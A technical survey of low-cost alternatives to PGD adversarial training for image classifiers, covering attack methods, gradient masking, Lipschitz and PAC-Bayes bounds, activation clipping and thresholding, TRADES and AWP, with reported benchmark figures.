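# Low-cost methods for improving adversarial robustness, compared with adversarial training

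## Adversarial training and why it is expensive

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to resist small, deliberate changes to its input that would otherwise lead to wrong answers. At each step, a program finds the change to each training input that would most harm the network's current performance, and the network learns from the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, and Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, still call its multi-step form the de facto standard. It is also slow. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, say it generally takes ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Researchers have therefore tried to achieve the same resistance with less computation by limiting the range of values inside a network, disturbing its weights during training, or changing the loss that training minimises.

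### Adversarial examples

The best-known illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which moved every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007. This corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, now classified it as a gibbon with high confidence.

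An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. In the usual setting, the attacker may alter every pixel value, but none by more than ε. An altered image x′ counts as an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x if it stays within this limit, is still a valid image, and the network's top-scoring class for it is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255 of the full range of pixel values. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, it is usually 4/255. Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, and resistance to attacks under one kind of limit carries over only partly to another.

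Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a network's output. Take one unit that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Larger images have more input values, so the same ε can change the total more. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the total moves by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why training on noise does so little. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending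 on the noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, though only against the simple attack they used.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a specified attack and budget. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, measured 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, argue that such a gap is to be expected, because ordinary training minimises the average loss on naturally occurring data and does not account for inputs chosen by an adversary.

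### Attacks that follow the gradient

To train a network, software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the direction in which to move each weight to reduce the loss. The same calculation, carried back one stage further, gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, and an attacker can use it to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of that gradient:

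x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. Every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget, ε, in one step. This is the worst change the budget allows for a simple linear classifier, but it may not be for a deep network, because the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss a distance ε away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient after each:

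x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The step size is α, and "clip" keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget. More steps make the attack stronger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

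The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the budget, and PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest, but experiments suggest that it does well enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The runs ended at different places, but their losses were very close, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

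### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, finding the change δ that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The trainer solves the outer minimisation, finding weights that keep even that worst loss small. If training could solve the inner problem exactly and bring its value close to zero, no permitted change to the training images would fool the network. PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, so the trained network resists attacks in tests but is not proven robust. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still starts from the same objective and the same two approximations, FGSM and PGD.

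With ten-step PGD, one step of training goes as follows.

1. The software draws a batch of images, say 128, and adds a small random change to each.
2. It runs the images through the network, computes the loss, carries the gradient back to the pixels, moves each pixel value by α and clips the result to the budget. It does this ten times, with the weights frozen.
3. It runs the finished adversarial examples through the network once more, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates the weights.
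4. It throws the adversarial examples away. The weights have now changed, so the next visit to the same images needs new ones.

The third item does not require differentiating through all ten attack steps, even though the best attack depends on the weights. Under the smoothness conditions of Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the input that maximizes it, with that input held fixed. Common networks violate those conditions, and PGD does not find the exact maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in experiments by Mądry and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 network reached the 45.8% robust accuracy given above and 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% clean accuracy under ordinary training.

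### Counting the passes

Training compute can be counted in forward-backward passes, each consisting of one evaluation of the network and one gradient computation. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch. In adversarial training, each attack step needs another full pass, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that a gradient with respect to the pixels takes about as much compute as one with respect to the weights. K attack steps and one weight update therefore take K + 1 passes per batch. A table in *SORA* (2026) gives the same count: one pass for ordinary training, two for single-step methods, three for two-step PGD and eleven for ten-step PGD. The rounder figure of "ten times" for ten-step PGD comes from counting only the attack steps.

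A run of 200 epochs (complete rounds through the training data) over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 10 million single-image passes in ordinary training and 110 million with ten-step PGD. Extra processors can handle the images of a batch in parallel, but not the attack steps, because each step starts from the perturbation that the previous one produced (*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, 2026).

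Adversarial training also tends to need a bigger network, which further increases the computation. Separating the classes with a margin of ε around every image takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and assigned every image to one class, although the same networks could learn from clean images. For CIFAR-10, they made the layers of their network ten times wider.

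The simplest way to reduce the computation is to cut K, the number of gradient steps. Single-step adversarial training, also called fast adversarial training, uses one gradient step to make its examples, so it needs two passes per batch. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that much of its weakness against PGD, which had led researchers to think it worthless for years, came from the starting point. Their network had 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD when the step started from the unaltered image, and about 44% with a random start. Single-step training is still prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy collapses to near zero partway through training while clean accuracy stays high. The "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues instead gets the pixel gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass. It repeats each batch m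 times and cuts the number of epochs by a factor of m, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training.

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes eleven passes per batch, but these shortcuts reduce that to two, or one. A method meant to save compute therefore has to compete with these faster versions too.

### Telling real robustness from apparent robustness

Attacks like PGD use the gradient to find adversarial examples, so a defence can make them fail by spoiling the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the model look more robust than it is. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains it with a thought experiment in which a classifier that used to output "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now outputs only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the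 attacker can't tell which direction to change it in. But the classifier still gets wrong every image it got wrong before. The attacker can train a substitute model that does have gradients, make adversarial examples for it, and use them on the original.

Masking can also happen by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 network whose raw class scores were so large that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD made almost no progress. When they divided all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, PGD found many more adversarial examples.

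OpenAI reported in February 2017 that the versions of adversarial training then in use masked gradients to some degree. Four months later, Mądry and colleagues published the multi-step version, PGD training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined it alongside other defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and concluded that it did not rely on masked gradients, though most of the others did. This finding largely explains why PGD training became the standard for comparison.

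AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled, is now the usual test. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can weaken it by careless tuning:

- Auto-PGD on the ordinary training loss. This is a form of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot flatten, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
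- FAB, another gradient-based attack, which searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image.

Croce and Hein offered this as a minimal test, which a weak defence can still pass. The stricter standard is an adaptive attack, which someone designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that designing these attacks cannot be automated.

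Comparisons with adversarial training also depend on when robust accuracy is measured. In ordinary training, longer runs seldom hurt. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images falls late in the run while it still rises on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% robust accuracy shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, but had dropped to 48.6% by the end. They recommend early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from the point in training where it performed best. If a new method is measured at its best point and adversarial training at the end of its run, the new method gets an advantage of about eight points that comes only from the timing.

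### Replacing, adding and adjusting

The methods that need less computation fall into three families. Range-limiting methods restrict the values that enter a network or pass between its layers. For example, activation clipping caps each unit's output at a fixed upper value, and activation thresholding sets outputs close to zero to exactly zero. Weight perturbation methods shift the weights in a direction that increases the loss before each update, so that training finds weights that still work when changed slightly. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does this during adversarial training, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does it during ordinary training on clean images. Loss-changing methods, of which TRADES is the best known, add a penalty to the clean-image loss for predictions that change under attack.

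Whether any of these methods saves compute depends on how it relates to adversarial training, which can differ even between methods in the same family. SAM and activation clipping can *replace* adversarial training. If they worked as well, they would avoid most of the compute, so the test is whether their robust accuracy under strong attacks comes near that of a PGD-trained network. AWP and TRADES *add* to adversarial training. Both still need the attack loop, so their value depends on how much robustness they bring for a pass or so more per batch. Activation thresholding, as Chen and colleagues use it, *adjusts* a finished network. It sets the thresholds in one scan of training images without any gradients, which typically takes minutes. They call the method almost cost-free, which is true for someone who already has a robust network. But the networks they adjusted had already been through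 adversarial training, so the total compute includes that training.

The number of passes per batch follows from the steps in each procedure. The AWP figure is for one weight-perturbation step, the default in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020).

| Method | Relation to PGD adversarial training | Passes per batch | With K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 1 | 1 |
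| Activation clipping | replaces it | 1 | 1 |
| SAM | replaces it | 2 | 2 |
| Single-step adversarial training | replaces it | 2 | 2 |
| PGD adversarial training | the yardstick | K + 1 | 11 |
| AWP | added to it | K + 2 | 12 |
| TRADES | added to it | about K + 2 | about 12 |
| Activation thresholding | adjusts its result | one forward scan, after training | 11, already spent |

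## What theory predicts for each method

Activation clipping needs one pass per batch and PGD adversarial training needs eleven, so clipping would save a lot of computation if it protected a network equally well. Clipping, thresholding, TRADES and AWP each come with a mathematical argument that the method should help. Each argument relies on an upper bound on something harmful, such as how far an attack can move a network's output, and the method is supposed to lower that bound. The prediction can fail if the bound is so far above the true value that lowering it changes nothing, or if the algorithm that people run differs from the one in the theorem.

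### The product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A small K limits what an attacker can do. Suppose a network's top score for an image exceeds the next highest by a margin m. If the attacker changes the image by a Euclidean distance r, the vector of scores moves by at most K·r, and the difference between any two scores moves by at most √2·K·r. The label therefore cannot change while r is below m/(√2·K). This is a proof for that image, and it covers every possible attack. PGD training gives no such proof.

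Computing K exactly is impractical for a deep network, so researchers bound it layer by layer. If one layer stretches distances by at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together stretch them by at most K₁·K₂. For L layers,

K ≤ K₁ · K₂ · … · K_L

For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, called its spectral norm. ReLU, a common activation function, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its constant is 1.

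The product is usually a large overestimate, because it is accurate only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the layer before it stretched most. For example, if one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged. The true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Ten such pairs in a row still change nothing, but the product is over a million. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with ε = 8/255 can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Proving robustness to changes of that size requires a margin of about 2.5 times K, which is infeasible if the only available estimate of K is in the thousands.

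K also means little without the margin. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that dividing all the weights by the same number shrinks a network's outputs without changing its decisions. K and the margin fall by the same factor, so the network is exactly as easy to attack as before.

### Clipping

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed replacing ReLU with a bounded version:

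f_t(x) = 0 if x < 0; x if 0 ≤ x < t; t if x ≥ t

This function has slope 1 between 0 and t and slope 0 elsewhere, so clipping never moves two values further apart: |f_t(a) − f_t(b)| ≤ |a − b|. The output also stays between 0 and t, so no attack can change any unit's output by more than t.

ReLU never stretches distances either, so for the same weights, clipping doesn't change the product bound. Any theoretical advantage has to come from the cap, t. Zantedeschi and colleagues compare two limits on how far a change Δx in the input can move the output F. The limit is M·‖Δx‖ with ReLU, where M is the product of the layers' constants, and t·‖**1**‖ with clipping, where **1** is a vector of ones. They stress that the clipped limit does not depend on the learned weights and is tighter if t is small enough.

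However, t·‖**1**‖ is the full width of the output range. This limit applies to any two images and does not shrink with Δx. A working classifier has to tell a cat from an aeroplane, and a limit that allows that difference in output cannot rule out an attack that produces it. The limit t·‖**1**‖ is tighter than M·‖Δx‖ only when M·‖Δx‖ is larger than the output range, and in that case neither limit is useful.

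The independence from the weights also fails at the last layer. A classifier normally computes its scores with a linear layer that has no clipping, so a score can move by up to t times the sum of the absolute values of the weights feeding it. Someone could halve t without changing the classifier by also halving the weights and biases going into the clipped units and doubling the weights coming out.

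There is still an informal argument for clipping. Zantedeschi and colleagues worried that small disturbances accumulate from layer to layer, and a unit already far above t doesn't pass them on. How often this happens depends on where the activations of real images lie. If t is too low, the network loses information it needs, and if t is too high, the clipped function behaves like ReLU. Clipping can also cause gradient masking, because the gradient through a saturated unit is zero. Theory gives little reason to expect a large gain from clipping, so a large measured gain may well be the result of gradient masking.

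### Thresholding

Chen and colleagues define their thresholding rule, the "forged function", as

f(x) = 0 if |x| ≤ c; x otherwise

Each layer has its own c, set to a fixed fraction of the largest activation the layer produces on a set of training images. The recommended fractions are between 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻⁶ (about 0.4% to 1.6%). In convolutional networks, the function goes before the convolutions in each residual block, and in vision transformers it goes into the fully connected layers.

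They point out that the product bound depends on the input direction that each layer amplifies most, which may never occur in real data. They therefore define an empirical Lipschitz constant, the largest value of ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ over the inputs x that the layer receives from an observed dataset. This constant never exceeds the spectral norm of W.

But the definition measures how much the layer amplifies the activations themselves, while an attack's effect depends on how much the layer amplifies a *change* in them. If an attack changes a layer's input by δ, the output changes by Wδ, and δ need not resemble anything in the dataset. Suppose W leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 10, and every observed input lies along the first coordinate. The empirical constant is then 1, but an attacker who adds 0.1 to the second coordinate changes the output by 1, which is 10 times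 the change in the input.

Lemma 2 is the paper's main theoretical result. Let A = WᵀW, whose largest eigenvalue is the square of W's spectral norm. If the thresholding function f sets the first k entries of an input vector h to zero, then A·f(h) = A′·h, where A′ is A with its first k columns replaced by zeros. According to the lemma, the largest eigenvalue of A′ is no greater than that of A.

The published proof relies on the Gershgorin circle theorem, which places every eigenvalue of a matrix in at least one of a set of discs. Each row has a disc centred on its diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. Zeroing k columns moves k of the centres to zero and can only shrink the radii, so the discs no longer reach as far and the upper limit on the largest eigenvalue falls. This does not show that the eigenvalue itself falls, since it could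 rise from 5 to 6 while the limit drops from 10 to 8.

The lemma is nevertheless true, and it follows from a standard result, the interlacing of eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of A′ are k zeros and the eigenvalues of C, the smaller matrix left after deleting the first k rows and columns of A. The largest eigenvalue of A is the maximum of vᵀAv over all vectors v of length 1. The largest eigenvalue of C is the maximum of the same expression over only those vectors whose first k entries are zero, so it cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of A. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a largest eigenvalue of 3, and removing its first row and column leaves 2.

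The lemma is true, but it does not guarantee robustness. The same reasoning applies to any rule that multiplies each activation by a factor between 0 and 1, such as clipping after a ReLU or halving every activation. In a ReLU network without biases, halving every activation satisfies the lemma but changes no decision, so it cannot change robust accuracy.

A more serious problem is that the lemma concerns one input at a time. As Chen and colleagues note, each input has its own A′, because different inputs have different small activations. An attack involves two inputs, the original and the altered one, and can push a unit's activation from one side of c to the other. With c = 0.1, an activation of 0.099 becomes 0, while an activation of 0.101 stays the same. The gap between them grows from 0.002 to 0.101, a factor of about 50. This factor grows without limit as the two values approach c from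 opposite sides. The forged function therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the product bound for a network that contains it is infinite. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which claims that the modified function's Lipschitz constant is at most that of the original.

In practice the damage is limited, because the jump is never larger than c:

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ |a − b| + c

Since c is around 1% of the layer's largest activation, one crossing probably matters little, but a layer can have thousands of units. Where an activation stays below c both before and after the attack, thresholding removes the disturbance completely. Whether the method helps therefore depends on how many units the attack pushes across the threshold and how many stay below it, and these numbers must be measured. Soft thresholding, a version used in signal processing, avoids the jump by also moving every remaining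 value towards zero by c. It never increases distances, and it satisfies Lemma 2. However, it would shift all the large activations of a trained network, which learned its weights without that shift.

### TRADES

The argument for TRADES starts by separating two ways in which a classifier can fail under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, work with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network that outputs one score, f(x), whose sign is its answer. The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can flip the answer. Every input that fails under attack falls into exactly one of these groups, so

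robust error = natural error + boundary error

The paper gives an example in which the two parts conflict. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into strips of width ε with alternating negative and positive labels. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, follows the strips exactly. A trivial classifier labels every input positive.

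| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In this example, the best classifier under attack ignores its input. This proves that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is possible, but it doesn't show that one exists for photographs. Every input in the example lies within ε of inputs that truly belong to the other class, whereas changing a photograph's pixel values by 8/255 does not turn a cat into a dog. If the classes lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier has no natural error and no boundary error, so any trade-off must come from limited data, limited networks or imperfect training.

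Gradient descent cannot minimise error counts directly, because a count stays flat until an answer flips. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the count with a surrogate loss φ, such as the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). Their main theorem is

R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + average of [ max over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ) ]

Here R_rob is the robust error, R\*_nat is the lowest natural error any classifier can reach, R_φ is the average surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, and R\*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ converts between excess error and excess surrogate loss, and is the identity for the hinge loss. The altered input x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x, and λ can be any positive number.

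The proof bounds natural error and boundary error separately. For natural error, it uses an existing result about calibrated losses, which are losses whose minimiser also makes the fewest mistakes. For boundary error, it uses the product f(x)·f(x′), which is negative for some x′ if an attacker can flip the answer. All four surrogate losses that Zhang and colleagues list equal 1 at zero and rise as their argument becomes more negative, so the penalty is at least 1 for every input near the boundary.

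Ordinary adversarial training also minimises an upper bound on robust error, the average of max φ(f(x′)·y). Zhang and colleagues argue that this bound may not be tight, but their own bound is not always lower. For example, either bound can be the lower one with the hinge loss when a perfect classifier exists.

- Suppose every input has a correct score of 1, which an attacker can pull down only to 0.1. No answer flips, so the robust error is zero. The adversarial training bound is 0.9, and the TRADES bound with λ = 0.1 is zero.
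- Suppose half the inputs have a correct score of 0.5 that no attack can move, and an attacker can pull the other half from 1 to −0.5. The robust error is 0.5. The adversarial training bound is 1.0, and the TRADES bound is above 1.25 for every λ.

The paper's abstract describes the TRADES bound as the tightest possible one that holds uniformly over all distributions and classifiers. For losses that fall to zero as the score grows, a second theorem constructs cases where the two sides of the bound are almost equal. The construction uses two input points and a score that is negative everywhere. Such a classifier always gives the same answer, so it has no boundary error, and a small enough λ brings the penalty close to zero. The theorem shows that no tighter bound of the same kind can hold in every case, but it doesn't show how tight the bound is for a useful network.

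Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on a real task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s with ε = 0.1. The gap between the two sides of the bound was between 0.0059 and 0.0068, depending on λ, which they call very small. But the network made almost no errors on this task. Its robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly double the robust error.

For more than two classes, the training loss is

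CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and KL measures how far the predicted probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. Zhang and colleagues call the step from two classes to many a heuristic. They also drop ψ⁻¹ and move λ from inside φ to outside the penalty, where it becomes the multiplier β = 1/λ. PGD may miss the true maximum, so the computed penalty can be too low to be a valid bound. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES.

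The design of the penalty carries over. It compares two predictions and contains no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. Raising β should reduce boundary error but increase natural error, as happened when Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

AWP addresses a different weakness of adversarial training, the robust generalization gap. This is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, which in one CIFAR-10 run in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reached 41 points. The method adds a second attacker, who changes the weights:

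min over w of max over v of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(w + v, x + δ, y) ]

subject to ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ·‖w_l‖ for every layer l

Each image gets its own δ, but all the images in a batch share one v. Each training step uses PGD to make the adversarial examples and one gradient step to find v. It then computes the training gradient at w + v, removes v, and keeps only the update.

The limit γ is relative to the size of each layer's weights, so that rescaling the layers doesn't change how strict it is. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change the function, but it would make a fixed limit on v ten times stricter for the first layer and ten times looser for the second. In the main experiments γ was 0.005, so v could be at most 0.5% as long as the layer's weight vector.

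Write ρ(w) for the adversarial training loss. The quantity that AWP minimises splits into two parts:

ρ(w + v) = ρ(w) + [ ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) ]

The bracketed term measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights change, which researchers call sharpness. A network with low sharpness is in a flat region of the loss.

The link from flatness to test performance comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average test error of a network with random noise in its weights. Neyshabur and colleagues give this form. With probability at least 1 − p over the choice of n training examples,

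E[test error(w + u)] ≤ training error(w) + { E[training error(w + u)] − training error(w) } + 4·√( (1/n)·( ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2n/p) ) )

Here u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every weight, and E is the average over that noise. The expression in braces is the expected sharpness. The square root is a complexity term that grows with the size of the weights relative to the noise. More noise shrinks this term but usually worsens the network's performance on its training data. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) finds the same tradeoff in a newer bound for networks that must tolerate noisy weights.

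To apply this to adversarial training, the AWP paper replaces ordinary error with robust error. This is valid because the theorem holds for any per-example loss between 0 and 1, and robust error is 1 if some permitted change to the input makes the network misclassify it and 0 otherwise. The paper then sets σ = α·‖w‖, which makes the complexity term constant and leaves sharpness as the only part of the gap to reduce. It prints the constant with 1/(2α), although the substitution gives 1/(2α²). More importantly, computing σ from the trained weights violates the theorem's requirement that the prior, a reference distribution over weights, not depend on the training data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) handles the same problem in its proof for SAM by fixing a list of candidate priors in advance and choosing among them,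 which makes the bound slightly looser.

The last step of the AWP argument replaces the average over noise with a maximum, on the grounds that an average cannot exceed a maximum. But Gaussian noise has no outer limit, and AWP searches only a small region around w. Foret and colleagues made the step rigorous for a region of radius r. They choose σ so small that the noise stays within r with probability at least 1 − 1/√n, and arrive at

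test loss(w) ≤ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of training loss(w + v) + √( ( k·ln(1 + (‖w‖²/r²)·(1 + √(ln n / k))²) + 4·ln(n/p) + smaller terms ) / (n − 1) )

where k is the number of weights. They also have to assume that adding noise to the weights does not reduce the test loss. They expect this to hold for a finished network but not for every w. The assumption is there because PAC-Bayes theory covers the average noisy network and people use the one without noise, a limitation that *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) notes for several bounds of this type.

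Such a bound hardly constrains the error rate of a real network. The ResNet-18 used in many of the AWP experiments has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. When r is 0.005‖w‖, the square root in the bound of Foret and colleagues is about 48, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. A condition in their proof implies that the bound stays above 1 unless r is more than seven times ‖w‖, and a perturbation that large would destroy everything the network had learned. The AWP version is even looser, with a complexity term above 8,000 when the noise has a total length of 0.005‖w‖.

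The PAC-Bayes bound does not account for the benefit of AWP, because the bound uses the average effect of random weight changes, while AWP trains against the worst case. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compared random and adversarial changes to the weights of a trained network. Random changes clearly raised the loss only at γ = 1, where they were as large as the weights themselves, while adversarial changes raised it far more at γ = 0.005. At the size AWP uses, the expected sharpness in the bound is therefore already close to zero, so reducing it further would barely improve the bound. Training with random changes that small barely helped, whereas training with AWP did help.

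Even a perfect bound on the gap would not be enough to predict test performance, which also depends on how well the network does on its training images. Among the methods that the AWP paper compared, adversarial training with early stopping had the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy. Raising γ to 0.02 flattened the loss further but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.

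### What the bounds can predict

A bound of 48 on an error rate could still be useful for comparisons if it rose and fell with the true error. Several groups have tested this for ordinary generalization, with mixed results. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on correct labels and on random ones, from which a network can learn nothing that applies to new images. Among the smaller networks, those trained on random labels had lower sharpness than those trained on correct labels. Combining sharpness with weight size explained the results better, but on MNIST it still did not explain why test error kept falling as networks grew beyond 128 hidden units.

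*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared worst-case sharpness with average-case sharpness. The worst-case version always gives a looser bound, yet it correlated better with generalization. This is consistent with the results for AWP, and it means that the tightness of a bound is a poor guide to which quantity is worth minimising. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures more stringently, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. No measure ranked networks reliably in every setting, though some did in a large share of settings.

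Researchers continue to use these bounds to choose changes to training. *S2O* (2026) starts from PAC-Bayes bounds on robust error and adds weight statistics to adversarial training. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) connects weight noise to the spectral norms in the product bound. Layers with smaller norms tolerate more noise, which tightens the robust generalization bound and enlarges the radius within which a classifier that votes under random noise is provably safe.

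A bound can support a prediction about the direction of a change, such as that a higher β will raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, or that flatter weights will narrow the robust generalization gap. It rarely shows whether the change on a ten-class image network will be half a percentage point or five.

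## Tests of clipped and thresholded activations

Clipping and thresholding protect a network only if attacks push its activations into the ranges that these functions flatten, and whether they do has to be measured. Researchers have built and attacked networks with restricted activations since 2017. Some restrictions require retraining the network, while others can be added to a trained network without further training. Most of the early experiments predate AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, and many relied on FGSM or a few steps of PGD. These attacks can easily fail against functions with flat regions or jumps.

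### Capped activations

Zantedeschi and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with ordinary ReLU and with a version capped at 1, then attacked each with FGSM at ε = 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The cap raised the accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 73.88% to 87.74%. It lowered accuracy from 61.88% to 58.51% in a network with a residual connection, which adds an early layer's output to a later layer's. They ran the rest of their experiments on the plain network only.

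The defence they recommend combines the cap with Gaussian noise on the training images, and most of the improvement seems to come from the noise. In one test, the attack took small FGSM steps until the network's answer changed. The average change needed, relative to the size of the image, was 0.202 for the undefended network, 0.440 with noise alone and 0.471 with noise and the cap. Accuracy under the same attack was 52.07%, 73.96% and 69.56% respectively, so adding the cap to the noise lowered accuracy. Each training image comes with ten noisy copies, so an epoch takes at least ten times as many passes as usual, close to the eleven times needed for PGD adversarial training.

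None of these tests measured the cap's effect against a strong white-box attack, in which the attacker can compute the defended network's own gradients. Every white-box test used some form of FGSM, and the stronger attacks were used only in transfer tests, where the adversarial examples were made for a different network. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, considered the bounded ReLU as a comparison for their own method, but it performed poorly in their preliminary tests.

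Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023) tested much lower caps in *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, using attacks that included ten-step PGD. They trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers and capped the activations in the second. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ε = 0.1 for FGSM and PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget because it searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

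| Test | No cap | Cap of 1 | Cap of 0.1 | Cap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.49 | 98.46 | 98.06 | 97.88 |
| FGSM | 41.77 | 41.24 | 68.04 | 92.37 |
| PGD | 9.47 | 7.45 | 39.79 | 89.61 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.56 | 8.07 |

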